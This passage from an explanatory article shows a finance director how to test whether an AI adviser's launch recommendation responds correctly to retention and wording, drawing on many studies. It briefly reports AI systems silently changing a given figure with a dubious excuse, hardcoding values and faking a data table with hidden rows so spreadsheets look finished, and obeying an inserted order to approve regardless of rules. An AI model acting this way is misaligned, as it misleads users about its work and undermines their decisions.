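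Timonen, Kozlova and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a similar calculation in *Decision support framework for mitigating failure demand in healthcare*. They study projects to reduce repeat calls and other demand that arises when a health service fails to resolve something the first time. Their model subtracts a project's cost from its discounted yearly savings, and they argue that a single result from such a model can be highly misleading because most of its inputs are uncertain. They provide a spreadsheet template for people without technical training, so a small company could use the method too.

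In *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) define an input's *probability of decision change* as the probability that learning its true value would make a different option the best one. To calculate it, they first find the option with the best average result under current uncertainty. They then fix the input at each of its possible values in turn, find the best option again, and add up the probabilities of the values at which the choice differs.

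In their example, someone chooses between three systems that protect against damage, costing €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The €15 million system has the lowest total of cost and expected damage. The damage is proportional to a cost factor with an average of €30 million and a standard deviation of €10 million, so uncertainty about this factor can greatly change the expected damage. But learning its true value would change the choice only 1% of the time. Learning the true strength of the cheapest system would change the choice 36% of the time, because that system becomes the best choice if it is stronger than expected. A chart that ranked the inputs only by their effect on damage could therefore lead the decision-maker to investigate the wrong one.

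For the launch, suppose the finance director had no reason to favour any particular retention rate before the pilot. After 40 of 50 customers stayed, Bayes' rule gives about a 45% chance that the true rate is below 78.5%. With the other inputs fixed, this is retention's probability of decision change, so retention is only slightly more likely than not to be high enough to support the recommendation.

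Launching is still the better choice on average, with an expected net value of about $300,000, because retention affects net value unevenly. A rate of 85% would add about $1.44 million, while a rate of 75% would subtract about $1.03 million. The probability of decision change does not reflect the size of these gains and losses, so she also needs to consider what a wrong choice would cost before paying for more information.

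### Should a model build the spreadsheet?

A language model can set up these tables quickly, but a spreadsheet or code should do the arithmetic so that somebody can inspect it. If a model writes "the decision reverses at 76% retention" in a chat, the number may not come from any calculation.

The evidence is encouraging for a problem this small. Grossman and Hsu gave Anthropic's Claude for Excel five business problems, the shortest 130 words long, and compared its spreadsheets with their own trusted solutions. They judged all of its formulas correct, apart from some glaring errors by Haiku, the weakest of the three models they used. Anthropic then removed Haiku from the product. The sensitivity tables they checked were accurate. Claude couldn't use Excel's built-in Data Table feature, so it put the whole calculation into one cell and copied it down the sheet. Tables built this way give wrong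 answers if someone later changes the main model, for example by adding a fourth group of customers.

In the longest problem, Claude also changed one of the figures it had been given. This affected only the sixth significant digit of the result, and Claude said the change made its method more stable. Grossman and Hsu didn't believe this, but they point out that a reader without the right expertise might have believed it. A similar change to retention, from 80% to 78%, would reverse the launch decision.

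Models do much worse on large financial spreadsheets. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on building 101 of them from scratch, and the best, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed only 16%. Passing also required good layout, documentation and error checks, so the pass rate is a poor measure of arithmetic. Judged on numerical answers alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the most accurate agent got only 59% of the medium and harder tasks right. The hardest tasks would take an experienced person up to 33 hours, while the launch calculation takes less than an hour.

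The causes of the errors are more useful to the finance director than the scores. Misread instructions caused 44% of the wrong answers, and poor professional judgment caused 28%. Only 11% came from building a model incorrectly despite clear instructions. Stronger agents made far fewer technical mistakes, but misreadings and errors of judgment remained. A finance director who checks only whether the formulas work could therefore miss the most likely problems, such as a model that applies the 20% growth to total subscribers instead of new customers.

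A fragility test also needs a spreadsheet that keeps working when its inputs change, and some of these did not. On one task, only one agent answered all 130 questions correctly, and its spreadsheet broke when key inputs changed substantially. In dozens of other spreadsheets, a cell meant to warn of errors could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in ten large financial models that experts graded. GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%, compared with 77.2% for human professionals. Both AI systems often entered fixed numbers where formulas should have been, so the spreadsheet looked finished but those results didn't update when an input changed. One of them imitated a simple data table with about 88 hidden rows in white text. Newer AI models have replaced both, but later results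 from Poeltl and colleagues suggest that AI systems still produce inflexible spreadsheets.

A model may give wrong answers about an existing workbook that a user uploads. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tests whether models can answer a colleague's questions from professional workbooks, and the best model scored below 40%. The evidence in those workbooks can be spread across several sheets, comments and images, so a single sheet with labelled inputs should be easier for a model to read.

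The finance director can avoid most of these problems by giving each input its own labelled cell and using one formula:

> net value = customers at launch × (1 + x + x²) × (margin × 1.1 / (1.1 − r) − cost of winning a customer) / 1.1^(months of delay / 12) − cost of launching

She should then try values for which she already knows the answer. Growth of 10% should give exactly zero, and retention of 79% should give about +$104,000. If the result stays the same when she changes an input, the spreadsheet probably contains a fixed number where there should be a formula.

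If the model lists yearly cash flows instead, she should check how it discounts them. Excel's NPV function assumes that the first amount arrives one period from now. If the model enters the cash from launch-day customers as the first amount and subtracts the $3.6 million separately, it discounts every customer's cash by one year too many. This error makes the launch appear to lose about $21,000 and reverses the recommendation, even though the formula looks normal.

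## How do you find the point at which the model's own advice changes?

In the spreadsheet, the reversal point for retention is 78.5%, but the model may stop recommending the launch at 85%, at 70% or not at all. The value at which its recommendation changes is its *change point*.

The calculation already shows whether 80% retention is enough, so the finance director needs the change point only to judge the adviser. If its recommendation barely changes with a number she can check, she has little reason to trust it on matters she can't calculate, such as how competitors will react.

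### Asking the model what would change its mind

The quickest way is to ask the model, "What would have to be different for you to recommend keeping the money?" Researchers call the reply a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*, meaning a changed version of the input that, according to the model, would have produced a different answer. Anyone can check it by giving the changed input to the same model in a new session.

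Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on a large scale. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, given their age and education. It also predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease, given four facts in each case. They gave each model every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

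They then asked each model to change the inputs so that its own answer would flip. One prompt allowed any change, and another asked for the smallest change that would work. The table gives the average share of attempts that flipped the answer and the best score any model achieved at naming the exact smallest change.

| Task | Input combinations | Flipped when any change was allowed | Flipped when asked for the smallest change | Best score for the exact smallest change |
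|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,920 | 97% | 36% | 31.5% (Gemma 2 27B) |
| House prices | 1,600 | 96% | 20% | 23.9% (o3) |
| Heart disease | 1,936 | 98% | 27% | 19.0% (DeepSeek-R1 32B) |

When the models could choose any change to the inputs, they nearly always flipped their answers, but they changed the inputs much more than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. The equivalent reply about the launch would be "I'd keep the money if retention were 40%", which is probably true but wouldn't help someone wondering about 78%. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed the inputs too little to flip their answers.

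Models seem to fail at this because they don't predict their own behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to in the 30 samples of its reasoning that the researchers read, and explicit instructions to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When the researchers put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, 91.4% of its failed changes failed under all 50. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for o3, which made no mistakes when picking the closest of four houses to a given one.

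*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found similar failures in seven open models across six datasets. In one example, a Llama model had to rewrite a maths problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

The earlier conversation also affected the check. Mistral Small's rewritten maths problems never produced the target answer in a new session, but they did 86% of the time with the earlier conversation present. If the finance director asks the model to confirm its change point in the same chat, it may confirm a number that wouldn't change its advice in a new one.

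*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Each model edited the text to try to flip its own answer, and each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the share of edits that succeeded. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model succeeded 3% of the time on film reviews and the largest Qwen model 94%. Asking a model to identify the decisive words before changing them made the edits smaller but no more likely to flip the answer.

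Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no such advantage for more capable models. The difference may come from the tasks. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review is more than enough to change the verdict, but a retention rate has no obvious opposite, so the model has to estimate where its answer would change.

### Do newer models know themselves better?

Most of the models in those experiments are now old. Research on newer models is less direct, but it offers little reason to trust a number a model gives.

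The closest comparison is *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026), which asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, how much of an object must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. It then showed them line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in. In one case GPT-5 mini set its threshold at 50%, noted that an apple was "predominantly white" and still answered "red". For objects with a familiar colour, it broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. A model advising on a launch may have a default view of subscription products that is as strong as its association of apples with red.

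Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. So a model's account of what would change its mind may be a sensible guess about what would change any adviser's mind.

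*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. Six models, most of them small, had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In one success, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In one failure, a model changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not change its answer. Two of the six models judged whether the changes were realistic, including some they had made themselves. No doctors checked these judgments, so the success rate is approximate.

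*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

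These findings are compatible, because knowing that retention matters is much easier than knowing that the answer will change at 78.5%. Training might narrow the gap. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which specially trained models reported how heavily they weighed different attributes, and the reports matched their choices moderately well (correlations of about 0.5). But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which models did barely better than chance at predicting which of two decision rules they would use.

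The finance director can still ask the model what would change its recommendation and use the reply to decide which inputs to vary. If the reply includes a figure such as 78.5%, the model has probably solved the same equation as the spreadsheet. That would be a good sign, but it wouldn't show that the model's recommendation changes at 78.5% when the retention rate in the brief is varied.

### Rerunning the brief

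The alternative is to change the number in the brief, ask for a recommendation again and see what happens. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Fix the wording and the answer format.** Every session gets the same prompt, for example:

> Using only the brief below, recommend whether the company should launch. Give your reasoning in at most 200 words. End with a line that contains only LAUNCH, DO NOT LAUNCH or UNCERTAIN.

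2. **Run the base case 20 times.** Each run needs a new session with memory switched off. This gives the repeat-run baseline and shows whether the original "launch" was typical. If most runs advise against launching, the first answer was an unlucky draw, and the search should go up from 80% instead of down.

3. **Change one number and run the new version 20 times.** The finance director should start with a value far enough away that the advice ought to change, such as 60% retention. Any other line that depends on retention has to change too. If the brief also mentions a pilot that kept 40 of 50 customers, a version with 60% retention contradicts itself. The simplest solution is to leave the pilot out of every version, including the base case.

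4. **Halve the interval.** If most runs say "launch" at 80% and "do not launch" at 60%, the next value to try is 70%. If most runs at 70% say "do not launch", the change point lies between 70% and 80%, so 75% comes next. She can stop when the interval is as narrow as she needs.

5. **Check one or two values outside the final interval.** Halving assumes that the advice changes only once.

6. **Change several inputs together.** At 79% retention, 17% growth and a three-month delay, keeping the money is better, although none of these changes reverses the decision alone. A model that recommends launching in all four cases may be treating each change as too small to matter without adding them up.

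Suppose the runs produce these results, with every other answer being "do not launch":

| Retention in the brief | 60% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Launch" in 20 runs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 18 |

The majority changes between 78% and 79%. The search took 120 runs, while testing every whole percentage from 60% to 80% would have taken 420. Doing 120 runs by hand is tedious, but a short script can send them through the developer's programming interface. The script should use the same model and settings as the chat that produced the original advice, as far as the developer allows, because with a different setup the advice could change at a different percentage.

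Each of the six retention rates is best tested in its own prompt, although listing them all in one would save time. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that a model's verdict on one item depends on the other items in the same prompt. A list of falling retention rates also makes it obvious that the answer should change somewhere.

The brief should also omit the calculated reversal point. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), models reviewing code had to report a probability, and some prompts stated the threshold at which they should reject the code. A Mistral model never reported exactly that number in 80 attempts when the prompt omitted it, but did so 37 times when the prompt included it. If the brief mentions 78.5%, the model's advice might likewise change near 78.5% because the model copied the number.

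Step 5 is necessary because a decision can flip and then flip back. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank's lending model in which a change in hours worked flips the decision, but a larger change in the same direction reverses it. That example uses an older type of machine learning. It would be strange for an AI adviser to recommend launching at 65% retention but not at 75%, and twenty more runs at 65% would show whether it does.

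### How many runs are enough?

A single run at each value can't separate the effect of retention from chance. *When Policies Change Probabilities* measured how far reported probabilities moved when the prompt changed and when the same prompt was rerun. For DeepSeek, the figures were 0.174 and 0.154, so nearly all of the apparent effect could have been chance. For Mistral, they were 0.114 and 0.046, so the changed prompt clearly had an effect.

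Suppose the model recommends "launch" in 18 of 20 runs at 80% retention and in 15 of 20 at some lower value. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often a gap at least this wide would appear if retention made no difference and the 40 answers, 33 for launching and seven against, were split at random into two groups of 20. That happens about 41% of the time (p = 0.41), so the difference is compatible with chance.

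If the lower value had produced 11 instead of 15, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as statistically significant, so retention would probably have affected the advice. An online calculator can run the test.

A difference can be significant without the recommendation flipping. A majority of runs, 11 of 20, still recommend the launch, although the advice has become much less consistent. The gap between 18 and 15 isn't significant, but that doesn't prove that retention has no effect. The same proportions in 100 runs at each value, 90 against 75, would be significant, with p at about 0.01.

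The test can detect very little with only a few runs. Three runs at each value can never give a significant result, because even a complete reversal, from three to none, has a p-value of 0.10. With five runs, a fall from five to one is barely significant, and a fall from five to two is not (p = 0.17). Twenty runs at each value is a reasonable compromise for a $3.6 million decision, though five may be enough for a rough check between values as far apart as 80% and 60%.

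Chance can also send the search in the wrong direction. If the model would recommend launching 60% of the time at some value, about one in eight batches of 20 sessions will still contain fewer than ten recommendations to launch. The finance director should therefore run more sessions at any value where the number of launch recommendations is close to ten, and describe the change point as a range.

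She should also avoid testing every pair of values and reporting only the gaps that pass, because the more pairs she tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Instead, she should decide in advance to compare the base case with the lowest retention rate she considers plausible.

### Comparing the change point with 78.5%

If the advice changes near 78.5%, as in the invented results above, the model is probably responding to the numbers in roughly the right way, though the match could also be luck.

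Changing the growth figure can show whether the model uses it. If growth in new customers falls from 20% a year to zero, the calculated reversal point for retention rises to 81.5%, so a model that uses both figures should advise against launching at 80% retention. If the model's advice still changes between 78% and 79%, it may be applying a rule of thumb about retention and ignoring growth.

How sharply the advice changes also matters. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) estimated how strongly models believed, for example, that a patient had kidney disease, and compared those beliefs with the models' decisions. The most capable models came close to switching at a definite threshold, while weaker ones changed gradually and erratically. If the counts drift from 13 to 11 to 9 as retention falls by 20 points, the model technically has a change point, but its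 advice doesn't switch sharply there.

If the advice changes well before retention falls to 78.5%, say at 85%, the model will advise keeping the money in most runs of the base case. This may be an error or a reasonable judgment about risks that the formula leaves out. The formula treats 80% retention as certain and assumes that every subscriber brings in new money. If lost one-off sales cut the average margin to $560, the reversal point rises to 80.6%. A ten-year forecast raises it to 80.5%. A switch at 85% would need some further reason, because neither change raises the reversal point that far.

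The finance director can ask for those reasons directly by adding a line to the prompt in a few extra sessions:

> First calculate the net value of launching. Then list any reasons outside that calculation for recommending something different, and say how much each one matters.

If the calculation is right and the model would still keep the money because the company might struggle to survive a $3.6 million loss, the early switch reflects a different attitude to risk. She can accept or reject that attitude, although the brief asks only for the most money. If the calculation is wrong, the early switch is a mistake. When a reason involves something measurable, such as lost sales, she should add it to the spreadsheet and compare the point at which the model switches with the new reversal point.

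If the model still recommends launching at 70% retention, its advice is harder to defend, because the launch would lose about $1.47 million. The model may have skipped the calculation, given a sycophantic answer, or counted benefits outside the formula, such as subscribers' later purchases of other products. Those benefits would have to be worth at least $1.47 million in today's money, and the brief gives no evidence for them.

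Sometimes the advice never changes. To confirm this, the finance director should try an extreme value, such as 40% retention. Each customer would bring in about $943 in today's money but cost $1,000 to win, so the launch would lose money on every customer, on top of the $3.6 million. If the model still recommends launching, it isn't using the retention figure in any meaningful way.

This can happen even when a prompt includes everything the model needs. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models the probability that an answer was correct and the minimum probability at which they should give it. Raising that minimum barely affected their decisions. These models were fairly small, so a leading commercial one may well do better, but the experiment shows that a model can fail to act on a number in its prompt.

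The model may also advise "do not launch" at every retention rate because it is calculating correctly from an assumption nobody gave it. If it stops its forecast after five years, for example, the launch loses about $143,000 even when no customer ever leaves. Stating the right forecast length in the brief might then change the recommendation.

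## How often does AI advice change when nothing relevant has changed?

Any edit to a prompt can change the reply, even if it leaves every fact the same. So if the model recommends launching at 80% retention but not at 78%, the finance director needs a control before she attributes the change to retention. She can keep retention at 80% and change only the wording, by rewriting fact 5 in the brief as "From one year to the next, 20% of customers leave".

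She can run the reworded brief 20 times and compare the results with her 20 runs of the original. If the advice differs by more than it does between repeated runs of the same brief, the change point she found may hold only for the original wording.

### Chances of success and chances of failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale control of this kind. Its benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, contains 240 invented decisions, split equally between health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, somebody is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third, more neutral prompt gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each decision has all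 three prompts at four different probabilities of success, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt once, at temperature zero, with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The researchers had complete sets of answers for 6,644 groups, each covering one model, one decision and one probability. The recommendation differed between the success and failure wordings in 2,153 groups (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63% of all groups), and the other changes all involved "uncertain".

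When the advice changed, it was nearly always more cautious after the model read about the chance of failure than after it read about the chance of success. In 1,301 groups, the advice went from "uncertain" with the success wording to "no" with the failure wording. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Counting only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have missed them.

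| Model | Recommendation changed | Changed directly between "yes" and "no" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier. The wording also had more influence when the proposal was unlikely to succeed. Each model rated the proposal's risk from 1 to 5, and the failure wording raised that rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by 0.11 when it was 80%.

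Because the main experiment ran each prompt once, it couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. A follow-up ran every prompt three times with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 32 of the decisions, rewritten in a more conversational style.

| Comparison | Recommendations that differed |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | 7.1% |
| Success wording against failure wording | 34.2% |
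| The same, with an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| The same, with both probabilities stated | 6.7% |

Wording therefore had a real effect, almost five times the repeat-run baseline. Stating both probabilities seems to remove it because the researchers turned both versions into the same sentence, which gave the 60% chance of a positive outcome first and the 40% chance of no positive outcome second. The models were then answering identical prompts, so their answers could differ only by chance. Stating both is still useful to someone asking for advice, who would send the same prompt whichever wording came to mind first. The result doesn't show what would happen if the 40% chance came first.

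Zhang and colleagues also caution that consistent advice can be consistently wrong. Most of the decisions they test have no correct answer, because the prompt leaves out details such as how much the startup investor could gain or lose. A human adviser who heard "there's a 40% chance it won't work" might reasonably suspect that the speaker was worried, and advise more caution. The models may have learned to respond the same way. That would be sensible in conversation, but it's a problem for the finance director, who doesn't want her choice between the words "stay" and "leave" to count as evidence about the product.

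### Advice that was already unsteady

Rewording has more effect when the model already gives different answers to the same text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided who was at fault. Another model then rewrote each dispute in 11 ways, and the same four models judged the new versions.

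Removing a sentence, or adding or changing a trivial detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Adding a remark such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" flipped 10.8%. Retelling the dispute in the third person, or as an ordinary first-person account without the forum's slang, flipped 24.3%.

The researchers attribute the 7.5% to chance, because three runs of the original text disagreed on an average of 8.3% of disputes. That baseline is too high because it doesn't count changes in the same way as the test. Three runs have several chances to disagree with each other, while each rewritten dispute had only one chance to differ from the original majority verdict. Small edits may therefore have had a slight effect.

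Verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time when a model had blamed only the other person in the dispute and 54.0% of the time when it had blamed nobody, although the paper also gives 30.2% for the second group. All four models were also more likely to change their verdict on a dispute if they had given mixed verdicts on the original text. It's hard to say how strong this link is, because the paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 while its results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. Even so, the finance director should expect the wording to matter more if the base case splits 12 to 8 between launching and not launching than if it splits 20 to 0.

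The changes don't always favour the user, so sycophancy doesn't explain all of them. In one dispute, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her very anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him.

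Changing the instructions also changed verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, where developers put text that applies to the whole conversation, changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that such choices matter more than how the dispute is told. These figures probably overstate the effect on a typical dispute, because the sample had equal numbers of each verdict and so included more of the easily changed ones than usual. Even so, the finance director should measure a new baseline if she changes the answer format or moves from the chat window to a script.

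### A comparison with doctors

It can be hard to tell whether a rewording is irrelevant. A patient who sounds frightened might be sicker, for instance. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Sense and Sensitivity* by asking doctors as well as models. Five models read 6,232 versions of medical cases and decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the description more colourful or more anxious. Ten physicians judged many of the same versions. The study used the majority view of three physicians on the original case as the correct answer.

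GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's description became more colourful, its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. To check that the rewriting hadn't changed the medical content, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority answer stayed the same.

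| Adviser | Change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians look steady in this table largely because the researchers kept only cases in which the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed. The fall for DeepSeek is also doubtful, since its results for the three decisions average −10.9. The models' losses in accuracy are still worrying, because they occurred in cases where the new wording gave most doctors no reason to change their answer. More answers may have changed than these figures suggest, because accuracy stays the same if a rewrite spoils five correct answers and fixes five wrong ones. All five models are now old or fairly small, so newer ones may do better.

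### Telling the model to be cautious

If a company adds "we are a cautious business" to its brief, that is relevant to the choice between launching and keeping the money, because launching is riskier. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice where caution shouldn't matter. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had to choose between two projects with exactly the same risk, one with a net present value of $12 million and the other $7 million. As the researchers told the model to be more and more risk-averse, it eventually chose the $7 million project.

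They then left the prompt unchanged and directly increased the activity inside the model that they had linked to risk aversion. The model chose the $12 million project at every strength they tried. The written instruction seems to have affected more than the model's risk aversion. For example, it reduced activity linked to capital budgeting and increased activity linked to hedging.

Chen and colleagues also tested the much larger GPT-5.5, but only on choices between a safe investment and a risky one. Its preference changed in sudden jumps, even when they raised the requested risk aversion by one percentage point at a time. These jumps don't show that GPT-5.5 would pick the worse project. The finance director can check her own model by inventing two suppliers who would run the same launch, one for $3.6 million and one for $3.8 million. However cautious the company is, the model should choose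 the cheaper one.

### Why emotional stories made little difference

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that irrelevant text had almost no effect on models' decisions. They had eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apply written rules to nine cases about loans, emergency care and grade appeals. In one case, the applicant's credit score was 672 and the minimum was 680, so the correct decision was to refuse the loan. The researchers added either a distressing story about the applicant's housing or a passage of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden.

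Across all cases, the approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional stories (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Decisions differed in only 2.9% of matched pairs, and similar numbers changed in each direction. Removing the instruction to ignore the story made no clear difference, and neither did a version that both removed the rule against considering the story and placed it among the facts.

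These results most likely differ from those of the other studies because a rule settled each case. Once a model has compared 672 with 680, a story has little left to influence. No such rule settled the question about the friend's startup or the arguments on Reddit. Chun and Elkins saw a hint of this in an extra academic case, which depended on whether someone had made "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals there by 8.2 points, although the confidence interval included zero.

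They also did not reword the decisive fact. The story appeared alongside the credit score, whereas Zhang and colleagues reworded the probability that the decision depended on. A test closer to theirs would have described the applicant's score as "eight points too low" instead of giving it as 672.

The available answers probably also explain some of the disagreement. The loan cases allowed only two decisions, while nearly all the changes in FrameBench-HPS involved the answer "uncertain". But they can't explain all of it, because the medical decisions were also yes or no, and some models changed many of them.

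In the two-project experiment, $12 million against $7 million was as clear a comparison as 672 against 680, but the added text was an instruction about how to decide. That may explain why the result seems to contradict the others. Chun and Elkins found that models were vulnerable to instructions too. When they inserted an order to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost unaffected.

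None of these studies varied the type of task, the altered text and the available answers one at a time, so this explanation is partly guesswork. If it's right, the launch falls between the loan and the startup. The brief contains enough figures to determine an answer, but the model has to do a calculation that it might skip. Asking the model to do the calculation first should make the launch more like the loan, and the finance director can rerun the rewording control to see whether it helps.

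### When the advice should change

A model that always recommends launching would pass every rewording test, so the finance director should read the results alongside her runs at 60% retention. The table shows how many times three imaginary models might recommend "launch" in 20 runs.

| Model | Original brief | Reworded brief | 60% retention | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 17 | 1 | Steady, and responsive to retention |
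| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | Ignores retention |
| C | 18 | 9 | 1 | Responds to retention, but also to wording |

Model B would look the most reliable if we checked only for consistency. To avoid this mistake, Chun and Elkins also changed decisive facts in their cases, for instance by raising the credit score from 672 to 700. The models made the correct new decision in 82.2% of these checks. They did so at least 97% of the time in four of the financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals, where they had to judge whether the student's documents were good enough. Some of the models' apparent resistance to emotional stories in those two appeals may therefore be a general failure to respond to changes in the case.

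A large change in advice can also be correct. Search Engine Journal describes a study by Clovion AI, which sells tools for monitoring what AI assistants say about brands. Clovion held 69,120 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 36 categories of business software and financial technology. When it repeated a question such as "best CRM tools?" (software for managing customer relationships), 90% of the recommended list stayed the same. Only 28% remained when it added "for a small team", and about the same share remained when it added "for a large enterprise".

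When Clovion added the detail about a small team, 72% of the brands disappeared. The article gives this figure as 62%, but 62 points is the gap between the two results. Some of this turnover is probably good advice, since a team of five and a bank rarely need the same software. But the article doesn't say whether the new products suited small teams better. It also doesn't mention a control with an irrelevant detail, such as "for a team on the third floor". If that had also replaced most of the list, the change would look more like instability.

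There are two other reasons for some caution about the figures. Clovion benefits commercially if companies worry about dropping off these lists, and a draft of its report put the number of contradictions between assistants at 33 instead of 330.

Suppose the finance director adds that the company will close the product after six years. Launching would then lose money, so the model should switch to "do not launch" in nearly every run. How much the recommendation changes doesn't tell her whether the model is unstable, so she needs to work out how the new fact should affect the decision before she reads the reply.

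### Controls for the launch brief

She should first make the wording neutral. "A loyal 80% stay" and "a fifth of customers abandon us" describe the same retention rate, but each adds an opinion, as do words such as "only" and "as many as". She should also choose either "we" or "a company" and use it in every session, given how much changing the narrator affected the Reddit verdicts.

Next, she can test the wording of the retention rate and the order of the options together. Half the runs say that 80% of customers stay, and half say that 20% leave. Within each half, "launch" comes first in half the runs and last in the others, both in the question and in the list of permitted answers. None of these studies tested the order of options in a business decision, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which the order of the possible labels changed moral judgments. Ten runs of each version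 might give these numbers of "launch" recommendations:

| Wording | "Launch" comes first | "Launch" comes last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80% stay" | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 17 of 20 |
| "20% leave" | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 20 |
| Total | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 26 of 40 |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap between the two wordings (p = 0.02), but it could easily produce the gap between the two orders (p = 0.74). Every run counts towards both comparisons, so 40 runs are enough. Testing the wording and the order separately against the same base case would take 60.

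She should also look at the 11 replies to "20% leave" that didn't recommend launching. If most are "uncertain", the wording has made the advice less definite, as happened to nearly every "yes" that the failure wording changed in FrameBench-HPS. If most are "do not launch", the wording has reversed the advice.

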